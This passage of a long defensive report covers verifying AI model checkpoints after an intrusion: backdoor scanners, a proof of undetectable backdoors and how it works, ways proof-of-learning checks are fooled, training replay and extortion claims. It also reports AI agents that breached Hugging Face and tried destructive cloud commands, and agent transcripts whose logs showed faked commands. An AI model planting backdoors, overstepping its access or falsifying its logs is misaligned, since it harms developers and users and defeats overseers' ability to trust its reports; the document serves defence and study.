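| Phi-4-mini | 12 / 12 | 3 / 3 |
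| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 / 12 | 2 / 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 / 3 | – |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 / 2 | – |
| Total | 36 / 41 | 5 / 6 |

In the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the output or ranked the trigger below the top ten. An earlier scanner, ICLScan, found fewer backdoors in the same families, even when the researchers gave it the exact sentence to look for.

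The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but its last step needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. For the fixed sentence, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers became. For insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. Detecting a backdoor that made a model give slightly worse medical advice would require another measure.

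The method also depends on memorised training examples. An intruder who edits the weights directly leaves none, and a model that has memorised examples may not repeat them. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models, though their comparison method strengthened it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss other kinds, and should be only one part of a wider defence.

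Nobody has been able to test these methods against a known real attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 review, found no publicly documented case in which investigators confirmed a learned backdoor in a released checkpoint. The detection rates come from backdoors that researchers installed themselves, and a skilled intruder who knows how the scanner works may evade it more often.

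A detector can also monitor a model's activations while people use the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with a simple classifier called a linear probe. The probe gave prompts containing the trigger a higher score than ordinary ones over 99% of the time, even though its training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Because the probe can raise an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, it is more useful for monitoring a restored model in service than for deciding whether to restore it.

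### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who supplies a trained classifier can hide a backdoor in it that nobody without the attacker's secret key can detect in a realistic amount of computing time. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer.

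| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can do | Give the model inputs and see its answers | Also read its weights, training data and random starting numbers |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Certain lattice problems, or for the network a problem called sparse PCA, are hard |

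For the black-box result, the attacker adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats some tiny details of the input as a signature on the rest, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original models disagree, so even a developer that could query both would find no difference. But someone who reads the weights may notice the checker, which the proof doesn't rule out.

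The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. In the random Fourier features method, a model computes many features of an input *x*, each of the form cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)), where *g* and *b* are random. Training sets only how much each feature counts towards the answer. The attacker chooses each *g* so that, for a secret vector *s*, *g* · *s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign, which reverses the classifier's answer. To anyone who doesn't know *s*, these choices of *g* look like ordinary random numbers.

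### Why real tampering can still be detectable

The theorem shows that no test can find every possible backdoor, but the one an intruder installs may not be hard to find. The white-box proof does not cover large language models trained in the usual way, and an intruder who quickly fine-tunes a checkpoint gets none of its guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggest that an attacker who relies on poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

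A developer may also know more than the inspector in the theorem, who has no independent record of the earlier model. A hash recorded before the attack would reveal any of these backdoors. To guard against the white-box attack, the developer could also choose the random starting numbers and check that training used them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot install a trigger whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn. If training on *m* labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with *m* labelled examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training procedure.

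Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept the trigger's rule secret. When the rule depended on one number in a secret position, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, the accuracy of both sides' models stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing.

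This doesn't help a developer that has no examples of the trigger, and finding one is usually the hard part. It is more useful once someone has caught a few triggered requests, because the developer can then try to learn the full rule and search its logs for other uses. The proof also doesn't cover an intruder who edits weights directly. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. An intruder with access to stored checkpoints could in principle do the same. Adding such a function to an existing model would probably leave an unusual pattern of changed weights, so comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint is still worthwhile.

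### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer that can't rule out a backdoor may try to remove it by training the model further on clean examples of good behaviour, but this often isn't enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. One kind, which trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can be made to survive further training of the usual kind.

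Another option is to add random noise to the model's inputs without changing the model, which can disrupt the small changes that activate a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this works for classifiers if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who expects this can design the backdoor to need a larger change, and the noise needed to disrupt that change might make the model useless. The method is also harder to apply to text than to images, because changing a word at random can change the meaning of a request.

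Kaneko describes later work by Goldwasser and others (2025) as "oblivious defense", which removes backdoors without detecting them. Its guarantees cover tasks with a simple mathematical structure, which writing text or code lacks.

For language models, targeted latent adversarial training is a more practical approach. It alters the model's activations during training to push the model as strongly as possible towards a chosen bad behaviour, while training the model to behave well anyway. The developer doesn't need to know the backdoor's trigger but does have to guess the behaviour, since training against insecure code, for example, may have no effect on a backdoor that leaks passwords.

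If staff have found some triggered prompts, they can try a more precise repair by turning off the internal features that cause the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. It found features that distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. Turning off some features could stop the switch, but the features that best detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour. Staff therefore need to test what turning off each feature does before relying on it as a repair.

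Staff also can't easily tell whether a removal method has worked when nobody knows the trigger, because the model may have behaved normally on every available test even before the repair. They can get some evidence by installing several backdoors of their own in a copy of the model, applying the same method and checking whether those backdoors still work. If any do, the method is probably too weak. Even if the method removes them all, the intruder's backdoor may survive, because the intruder may have installed it differently or trained the model to resist this kind of repair.

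## Can training be rerun to confirm or replace a suspect checkpoint?

A developer that still has a sound checkpoint from before the intrusion can rerun training from that point. To confirm a suspect checkpoint, staff repeat the original training with the same data in the same order and check whether they get the same weights. Engineers call this a replay. To replace the suspect checkpoint, staff train onwards from the sound one and discard the suspect one, so the new weights don't have to match the old ones.

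Replacing a suspect checkpoint by retraining from an earlier one is fairly ordinary work. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* reports that when Meta first ran its Prometheus cluster, faults interrupted training about 1,000 times a day for every 8,000 chips, and each time training restarted from the last saved checkpoint. Meta has since cut this to about 11 interruptions a day. Going back ten days is much more expensive than going back an hour, but it takes the same skills. The new model will have different weights but should be about as capable. Staff have to repeat its tests, and they can leave any data they doubt out of the new run.

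Confirming a checkpoint is harder than replacing it, but a match lets the developer keep everything it later built from the checkpoint. Confirmation can also be quicker, because staff can replay many parts of the run at once on different machines. If the original run saved a checkpoint every six hours, each six-hour interval can be replayed from the checkpoint saved at its start. The first interval starts from the sound checkpoint. If its replay matches the next checkpoint, that checkpoint is a good starting point for the second interval, and so on. Staff can rely on the last checkpoint only if every interval matches.

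### What a replay needs

| Item | Why the replay needs it | How staff can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, with optimizer state | The replay starts from it | A hash from before the exposure window |
| Training data, in order | Each step depends on the examples in it | Hashes of the frozen dataset version |
| Random seeds | They control shuffling and other random choices | A copy of the run's settings that the intruder could not edit |
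| Training code | It decides how each example changes the weights | A clean clone and a review of later commits |
| Software versions | Another version may do the arithmetic differently | The recorded digest of the container image |
| Log of the run | Engineers may have lowered the learning rate or skipped bad data | Storage that the intruder could not edit |

Replaying training with tampered inputs can make a compromised checkpoint look sound. If the intruder altered the training code in January and staff replay with the same code, they will reproduce the January checkpoint exactly, including any backdoor. Staff should therefore replay with code and data they have already checked. A match is then about the best evidence available that a checkpoint saved during the exposure window is sound, because tampering with the code, the data or the saved file would normally have caused a mismatch.

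Keeping the data in the same order takes planning because, in most training software, the order changes with the number of GPUs. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *OPEN-1B* by computing a single numbered sequence of training examples from the seed and the list of data files. A different number of GPUs changes only which GPU loads each example. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that similarly keeps each batch the same on clusters of different sizes.

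Some later training uses text that the model generates, which is hard to regenerate exactly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a language model can give different answers to the same question even when its settings rule out random choices. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, small differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them tend to grow. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run in which the two matched bit for bit, but the model had only 1.7 billion weights. A developer can avoid regenerating the text by saving every answer and its reward during the original run, then replaying the training from the saved copies.

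### Why two honest runs give different weights

Computers round nearly every result, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds the first 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

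GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different types of GPU split them differently. In some operations, the order of addition depends on which unit finishes first. Training software may also time several methods for a calculation and choose the fastest, which can vary from day to day. Each difference in the result is tiny, but every training step builds on the last, so the weights of two runs gradually drift apart.

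Most training software has a deterministic mode that fixes these choices. With the same seed, it should give identical results on the same machines, but it usually doesn't on other machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that three types of GPU produced different models even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings.

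Changing the number of GPUs can also change the result of a replay. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-weight model on four GPUs instead of two, and some of its predicted words changed before any training. The change affected 18 times as many words in a 4-bit number format as in bfloat16, so the lower-precision formats now coming into use make training harder to replay.

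A recovery can easily cause these differences. The developer may have lost some machines, rented others and installed newer versions of PyTorch to fix security flaws. Staff who want an exact replay may have to run the old software on the old type of GPU, on an isolated network.

### Making training repeat exactly

Srivastava and colleagues got matching results from different GPUs by doing each calculation in 64-bit numbers and then rounding to 32 bits. The 64-bit results usually differ only in the last few digits, which rounding removes.

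Rounding fails when the two results fall on either side of a halfway point. In whole numbers, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The original run therefore logs which way it rounded, and the replay rounds the same way. But if the original run got 2.0001 and rounded down to 2, a replay that got 1.9999 and copied the direction would round down to 1. To avoid this error, the original run logs nothing when a result is very close to a rounded value.

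The method exactly reproduced the training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million on all three types of GPU. The 500-billion-weight model used as an example earlier is more than 4,000 times as large as that language model. The developer also has to log the rounding during the original run, so the method doesn't help after an intrusion if the developer didn't keep that log.

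Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn have since made a whole pretraining run repeatable. Their model has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens of text using 48 GPUs. They fixed the order in which the numbers in each sum are added. They also replaced the standard random-number generators, which give different numbers on different chips, with one that computes each number from the seed and its position in the sequence. They hashed the model after every step and released a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer and get the same bits.

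With hashing on, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens a second, about 6.7 times slower than ordinary PyTorch's 1,136,000. The paper's summary puts the slowdown at about five times, but that figure leaves out the hashing. The company expects to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by moving that work to the GPUs.

Rhyner and colleagues found a way to make 4-bit training reproducible with less computation. Numbers in this format have so few digits that a GPU can usually add up their products without rounding, in which case the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. Their system checks for rounding and recalculates exactly any result that may have been rounded. It always uses the exact calculation for some operations, including attention. An 8-billion-weight model trained for 200 steps came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. The test was short, but the method handles far more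 kinds of change between runs than a deterministic mode does.

The table shows what each method would add to a 90-day run. The comparisons are rough because each group used a different baseline for ordinary training. Rhyner and colleagues cite the figure for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library.

| Method | What can change between the run and the replay | Reported slowdown | A 90-day run takes |
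|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core's deterministic training | Nothing; same machines and layout | 2% | About 92 days |
| CertiSum, with larger inputs | GPU maker and the division of work among GPUs | 11.8% to 60.5% | 101 to 144 days |
| OPEN-1B, without hashing | Almost any hardware | 5.2 to 6.8 times | 468 to 612 days |

For most developers, the first option is the sensible choice, because it adds only two days and lets them replay training on the same set-up. A run several times as long would be hard to justify only as preparation for an intrusion, although a company that wants outsiders to check its training may have other reasons for it.

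Large companies already compare training runs bit for bit to find faults. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a system at ByteDance that finds the first operation where two runs differ. The system has helped engineers diagnose more than twenty problems in production training. Investigators could use the same kind of comparison to find where a suspect run departed from an untampered one.

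### When a replay doesn't match

Like a failed hash check, a mismatch in an exact replay may come from an unreported hardware error, known as silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that such errors can permanently shift a model's weights. If this happened in the original run, a correct replay on healthy machines will not match.

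Staff should replay the interval again on a second set of machines. If the two replays agree with each other but not with the saved checkpoint, either something went wrong in the original run or someone changed the file. The recovery team can replace the saved checkpoint with the replayed one before investigators determine which happened, provided the inputs were sound. Training then has to resume from the replayed checkpoint, because every later checkpoint inherited the fault or the tampering.

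### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

A developer that didn't prepare for an exact replay can still check whether the replayed weights come close to the saved ones. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which was designed to let a company prove it had trained a model instead of stealing it.

During training, the company saves the weights every *k* steps. It also records which examples it used, a signature of those examples, and the training settings. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next *k* steps and gets new weights *W*′. If the company's own record for that step is *W*, the verifier accepts it when

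*d*(*W*′, *W*) ≤ *δ*

where *d* measures the distance between the two sets of weights and *δ* is the tolerance. The verifier tries to set *δ* above the differences that hardware causes but well below the distance between two separate training runs. To save time, it checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a faked record will contain sudden jumps.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) shows how to exploit the tolerance. An attacker with a stolen model invents a series of checkpoints leading to it, each less than *δ* from the one before. The attacker then alters the training examples so that training on them barely moves the weights. When the verifier repeats part of this training, the weights stay almost where they started, which is close enough to the next invented checkpoint to pass.

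The attack used a lenient test, with *k* = 100 and a tolerance of 10% of the distance between separate runs. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, objected that the verifier, not the attacker, sets these values, and that the attack stopped working when they made both ten times smaller. But they found other attacks that need less computation and work at other settings. In one, the attacker includes a few large, genuine training steps and fakes the rest, because the verifier checks only the largest changes. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how training behaves.

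An intruder who tampers with a checkpoint has an easier task than these attackers, because most of the training record is genuine. Consider the single-bit attack described earlier, which raised one weight from 0.75 to 1.5. Suppose the model has 86 million weights and an honest replay typically differs from the original by 0.0001 per weight. With the usual measure of distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, this noise comes to

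0.0001 × √86,000,000 ≈ 0.93

The bit flip alone moves the model by only 0.75, and the noise and the flip together move it by about 1.2, so a verifier with a tolerance of 1.5 would accept the altered model. Checking the largest change in any single weight would expose this flip, since 0.75 is thousands of times the typical noise, but an intruder could spread a different edit over many weights. Replaying training and comparing the results within a tolerance can expose a swapped model or a crude edit, but it can't rule out careful tampering.

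### Checking which data the model learned from

Closely matching weights also don't prove that the model learned from the recorded data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if someone can construct a second training record that uses different examples but leads to the same final model, both records pass, even though one includes examples that the other omits. An intruder might use a false record to hide poisoned documents. The developer can prevent this by adding a hash of each batch to its hash registry during training.

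*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a more direct test of the data. A model tends to do slightly better for a while on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint does no better on the examples in its record than on similar unused ones, the record is probably false. This takes much less compute than a replay because staff only have to run the model. The trainer must also commit to a random seed in advance. The paper's checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

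The method is better at finding a largely false record than at finding a few extra documents. Donaghy and colleagues point out that it could miss a backdoor installed with a few examples. Srivastava and colleagues add that the temporary improvement may not always occur.

### What a replay costs

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and saves a checkpoint every six hours, which gives 360 intervals. If the intruder had access for the last ten days, 40 intervals are in doubt, and replaying them takes 11% of the computing used for the original run. Replacing those ten days of training takes the same amount of computing, so a developer that can't replay them exactly should replace them.

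Replacing the suspect part of a run takes more computing than confirming it if the intruder was present earlier. Suppose investigators find after the run that someone had access from day 20 to day 30 and left nothing behind in the code or data. Confirming those ten days still takes 11% of the original computing, but replacing them means training again from day 20 to day 90, which takes 78%. An exact replay is most valuable here, and could save many times the computing lost to the 2% slowdown.

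Replaying only a random sample of intervals works badly against an intruder who edited one checkpoint. If training then resumed from the edited file, only the interval that ends with it will fail to match, because everything afterwards is ordinary training that started from the edited checkpoint. A random sample of 18 of the 360 intervals has a 5% chance of including that one. Altered training code is easier to catch if it affected every interval in the ten days, because a replay of any one of them with clean code would fail to match.

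| Intervals replayed exactly | Share of original computing | Chance of catching one edited checkpoint | Chance of catching code altered for all ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 18 of all 360 | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| Random 18 of the 40 in doubt | 5% | 45% | 100% |
| All 40 in doubt | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Staff should first replay one or two intervals from the exposure window. If the results don't match the saved checkpoints, the developer can start replacing the suspect checkpoint without replaying the rest. If they do match, staff still need to replay all the other intervals in the window before relying on the final checkpoint.

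Storage adds to the cost. A 500-billion-weight checkpoint with its optimizer state takes up about 5 TB, so keeping all 360 would take 1,800 TB. A developer whose replays reproduce the original checkpoints exactly can keep one checkpoint a day and only the hashes of the other three, which reduces the total to 450 TB. Staff can then replay a whole day and compare hashes every six hours. They can still replay different days at the same time, but the ten-day check takes at least a day instead of six hours. Hashes don't work if replays match only within a tolerance, because staff then have to compare the weights themselves.

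## What should be done when attackers claim to have altered artifacts?

An extortionist can send a one-line email claiming to have put a backdoor in a developer's model, whether or not the claim is true. To refute it, the developer has to check every artifact the intruder could have reached. Checking checkpoints saved during the exposure window may require replaying weeks of training, and even then no test rules out every possible backdoor. The developer therefore has to decide how seriously to take the claim long before it can finish checking.

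### How much weight a bare claim deserves

A claim is evidence of tampering only if intruders who changed something are more likely to make it than intruders who changed nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

odds after the claim = odds before × *P*(claim | altered) / *P*(claim | not altered)

where the two *P* terms are the chances that an intruder would make the claim in each case. Suppose investigators put the chance of tampering at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. The table shows how three claims would change that figure. The chances in the middle columns are invented for illustration.

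| Claim | Chance if they altered something | Chance if they did not | Probability of tampering afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threat that most extortionists would make | 60% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Vague threat, if real saboteurs usually keep quiet | 20% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Detailed claim that passes a test | 20% | 0.02% | 98% |

A vague threat barely changes the estimated likelihood that artifacts were altered, and may lower it. An intruder who wants people to keep using an altered model has good reason not to mention the alteration. For example, Prime Intellect's notice about its swapped model does not mention any message from the intruder.

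An attacker's claim doesn't deserve much more weight just because it is long and confident. Lawfare describes an extortion group, FulcrumSec, that uses AI to write detailed reports for security researchers and journalists. The group stole private models from the drug maker Novo Nordisk and demanded $25 million. It said that a team of AI agents had analysed the models, and that the models could save a competitor three to five years of work. FulcrumSec claimed theft rather than alteration, but an intruder could produce an equally polished report about a backdoor that doesn't exist.

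### Claims that a developer can test

A claim is much more useful if it names a file and gives the file's hash before and after the change. Staff can then compare the claimed hashes with the stored file's current hash and its entry in the hash registry.

| Hash in the registry | Hash of the stored file | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | *Y* | Someone changed the file, and the intruder knows about it |
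| *X* | *X* | This copy is unchanged, though another copy may not be |
| *Y* | *Y* | Nobody has changed the file since the developer recorded its hash |
| No entry | *Y* | The intruder has probably read the file, but may not have changed it |

The case in the last row can mislead a developer that has lost its registry. An intruder who only read the genuine file could compute its hash, present it as the "new" one and invent an old one. The intruder might then offer to send back the "original", which could be a tampered copy. If the developer installed that copy, it would introduce the tampering itself.

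An intruder may instead reveal a trigger phrase. Misbehavior in response to the phrase does not prove tampering, because people regularly find odd prompts that have the same effect on ordinary models. Staff should also try the phrase on a checkpoint from before the intrusion. If the older model misbehaves too, the intruder has probably just found an existing weakness. If only the newer one does, staff have a strong reason to withdraw it, although legitimate training between the two checkpoints could also explain the difference.

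A true claim about one file doesn't show that the others are safe. An intruder who changed three checkpoints could reveal only one, and the developer might repair it and keep using the other two.

### Claims made in 2025 and 2026

As of November 2026, there appears to be no public case of an extortionist claiming to have altered an AI developer's weights or datasets. The nearest cases involve code.

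In July 2025 a hacker who wasn't asking for money told reporters that they had planted an instruction in Amazon's Q coding assistant to wipe users' files. Amazon confirmed that a public release had included the instruction, and withdrew that version. The company said an error in the code had stopped the instruction from running.

The criminal group TeamPCP made a similar claim about LiteLLM, a free program that lets developers connect their apps to many language models. The hackers told Forbes that they had found the keys to LiteLLM's publishing platform and used them to release infected versions. Anyone who still has a copy of a release can test such a claim by comparing the copy with the source code.

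TeamPCP also broke into the French AI developer Mistral in May 2026, but there it advertised theft rather than tampering. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group offered 450 code repositories for up to $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them within a week. Mistral itself disclosed the tampering, saying the intruders had briefly contaminated some of its software development kits, the packages customers use to connect to its models. It denied that they had compromised its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

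In each of these cases, the public could download the software containing the altered code, so tampering was fairly easy to confirm. Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm or refute a claim about a private checkpoint.

Claims of altered artifacts may become more common. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that a group responsible for poisoning over 500 pieces of software has begun working with ransomware and extortion operators. Investigators should initially treat a claim from a group like this as more likely to be true than the same claim from a gang that only encrypts files.

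Extortionists also demand payment for things they can't deliver. The *JADEPUFFER* intruder demanded a ransom without having kept the key needed to decrypt the data. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) adds that nobody has verified that the intruder copied the data out before destroying it.

### The altered vaccine documents

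An intruder can also alter stolen copies and leave the originals alone. This happened to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, after intruders took documents about COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. EMA announced that some of the documents had appeared online (RAPS, 2021). On 15 January 2021, it added that the leak included internal emails from November, and that the intruders had manipulated some of them before publication, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

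After a closer investigation, EMA reported that the individual leaked emails were authentic, but that the intruders had selected and combined material from different users, taken screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added their own titles. This was more precise than the account in Euronews' *Hacked COVID-19 vaccine documents were 'manipulated' before release on internet* (2021), from which a reader could easily have assumed that the intruders had rewritten emails.

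EMA could establish this because it still had the originals. Outsiders mostly had to take its word for it, since the correspondence was confidential.

An AI developer could face the same problem if an intruder stole its weights, added a backdoor and published the result as the developer's own model. The developer could compare the leaked copy with its own in minutes. To convince anyone else, it would need a hash it had published before the leak, because it might have chosen a later one to suit its story.

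Hashes of individual files would not expose the kind of manipulation EMA found. An intruder could publish genuine test results from three different models under one title, as results for the model now on sale, and every file would still match its recorded hash. A signed manifest for each set of results would show that the files did not belong together.

### What to do when a claim arrives

Staff should first save the message, including the headers that record how it was sent, and copy the named file and the storage logs. They should stop any automatic deletion that could remove the file or logs. If the claim concerns a model in service, they should copy the machine's memory before restarting it, because a restart would erase a change like the one Eclypsium made.

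The developer can then ask for details it can test, such as the file's path, the date of the change, the hashes before and after it, and any trigger. It should not reveal which of its records survived. An intruder who learns that the registry has no entries for March can claim to have altered a checkpoint from March. Staff should open anything the intruder sends only on an isolated machine and never put it into service.

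The main task is to compare the artifacts with reference copies, and staff should do this whether or not the intruder answers. According to Help Net Security, Clark's advice after the second *JADEPUFFER* attack included keeping offline snapshots of production models. With a snapshot, staff can check a claim about a finished model in the time it takes to hash two sets of files. They can start with the artifact named in the claim but must still check the rest, because the intruder may have named a harmless one to keep them busy.

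If the intruder claims to have altered artifacts before the estimated start of the exposure window, staff should look for supporting evidence in older logs and backups. They shouldn't move the start of the window on the intruder's word alone, since a false early date could lead the developer to doubt every clean copy and discard good work.

Staff also need to find everything made from the named artifact. If the claim concerned checkpoint C in the earlier example, they would use the provenance records to identify D, F and G. Nobody should release these checkpoints or train new ones from them until staff have settled the claim. Waiting does little harm compared with discovering in August that a model begun in June must be discarded.

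### Withdrawing the model or keeping it in service

A developer should withdraw a model when the expected harm from serving it is greater than the cost of taking it down. If *p* is the probability that someone has altered it, *L* is the daily harm an altered model would do and *C* is the daily cost of withdrawal, this means withdrawing it when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose withdrawing a model costs $1 million a day and an altered model would do $10 million of harm a day. The developer should withdraw the model if *p* is above 10%. The vague threat in the first table raised *p* only from 5% to 5.9%, so the model can stay in service. The detailed claim that passed a test raised it to 98%, so the developer should withdraw the model immediately.

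A vague claim by itself is therefore rarely a good reason to withdraw a model. If a 5.9% chance that the model is bad is too risky, a 5% chance probably was too, and the developer should have acted when it discovered the intrusion. Customers may feel differently once the claim is public, but their reaction changes the business consequences of keeping the model in service without changing the probability that it is bad.

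The harm depends heavily on what the model can do. One that writes code or runs commands on customers' machines could do serious damage within an hour, while one that summarises articles probably could not. The developer might turn off the model's ability to run commands and leave the rest of the service working.

Often the best choice is to serve an older checkpoint that matches a hash recorded before the exposure window. Customers then get a slightly less capable model for a few weeks. This makes *C* much smaller, so the developer can withdraw the suspect model at a lower probability of tampering. Staff still have to check that the machines are running the older checkpoint.

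### Three grades of public assurance

After an intrusion, companies tend to reassure customers in similar language, but the evidence behind their assurances varies widely. The table lists three common assurances from weakest to strongest.

| Assurance | What the developer should have done | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of tampering" | Searched for signs of it | Logs of logins and of every write to storage, covering the whole exposure window and out of the intruder's reach |
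| "Verified against independent records" | Compared every artifact with a trustworthy earlier record | A hash registry that the intruder could not change; for anything made during the window, provenance records and the means to replay training |
| "Verified by an outside party" | Let someone independent repeat the comparison | The same records, with direct access to them and to the stored files, and a published account of what the outsider checked |

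A finding of "no evidence" is more reassuring when the search was likely to detect tampering. Suppose again that the chance of tampering is 5% before the search. If the search would find 90% of tampering and finds none, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If it would find only 20%, the chance falls to about 4%, and if the intruder wiped the logs, finding nothing hardly lowers it.

How much an outside check adds to an internal one depends on what the outsiders examined. A security firm that searches only incomplete logs will miss the same things the company's own staff would miss. If a company publishes the hashes of an open model and the public can check them against older copies, that is better evidence than a private report from a well-known firm.

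### Grading Hugging Face's statements

In its notice of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (apps that users run on its site), but it described its container images and published packages as "verified clean". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company hadn't seen evidence of tampering with any of these artifacts, which made the finding about the images and packages sound weaker than it was.

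The technical timeline of 27 July gives more detail on the evidence. The images and packages matched their expected digests, according to noze, so they get the middle grade, provided the agents could not alter the company's store of those digests.

The new wording was firmer about customers' models and datasets. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the agents accessed five customer datasets, and "no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected". The claim about models and datasets still appears to rest on a search of logs, so it belongs near the top of the lowest grade. According to Breached.company (2026), network rules blocked the agents' attempts to reach the main production database, and every destructive command they sent to the cloud service was a trial run, which checks permissions without changing anything.

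Investigators were right to compare the agents' logs with Hugging Face's own records, because an agent's logs can be false. Breached.company reports that METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, meaning the log showed one command while a different one ran. Those transcripts came from OpenAI's test, while the logs Hugging Face recovered came from an outside machine, so they may not have been faked in the same way. Still, relying on the agents' logs alone would have made the investigation much weaker.

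None of the public statements reaches the highest grade, because no outsider has published a check of Hugging Face's artifacts.

### Grading Prime Intellect's statement

Prime Intellect reported that an intruder had replaced a model, so its assurances concern everything else. After a thorough search, it found "no evidence" of access beyond the affected cluster, but that wording is still the lowest grade of assurance.

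The company also states flatly in the notice that nobody modified any other model on the platform, but it does not report comparing those models with an earlier record. For the open models it serves, it could probably do this easily by hashing its copies and checking them against the files their makers published. If it listed the hashes and the date of the check, that claim would move up to the middle grade. The notice names no outside investigator.

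In May 2026, malicious packages from TanStack, a collection of free software for web developers, infected two OpenAI employees' devices. TechNadu reports that the intruders took some credentials for specific code repositories. OpenAI said it had no evidence that they had compromised its wider systems, models or software releases, which is another assurance of the lowest grade.

### Wording an assurance

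In his account of the Hugging Face intrusion, Dubach recommends separate sentences for what intruders accessed, what they modified and what the company then published. He also labels each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. This is sensible, because a company can be certain that an intruder had permission to change its code but much less certain that the intruder never changed it.

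Companies should also date their corrections. Hugging Face first gave the length of the whole campaign, about four and a half days, and later clarified that the agents had spent only about two and a half days inside its systems. Anyone using the first figure to decide which files to check would have checked more than necessary, which does little harm. If the correction had lengthened the period instead, they would have needed to know exactly when it appeared and which earlier checks to repeat.

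A developer that has checked most of its archive could report that 940 of its 1,000 checkpoints match hashes it recorded offline before the intrusion, that it has withdrawn the other 60, and that no outsider has repeated the comparison yet. This is less reassuring than "no evidence of tampering", but a customer can look up whether the model they use is among the 940.
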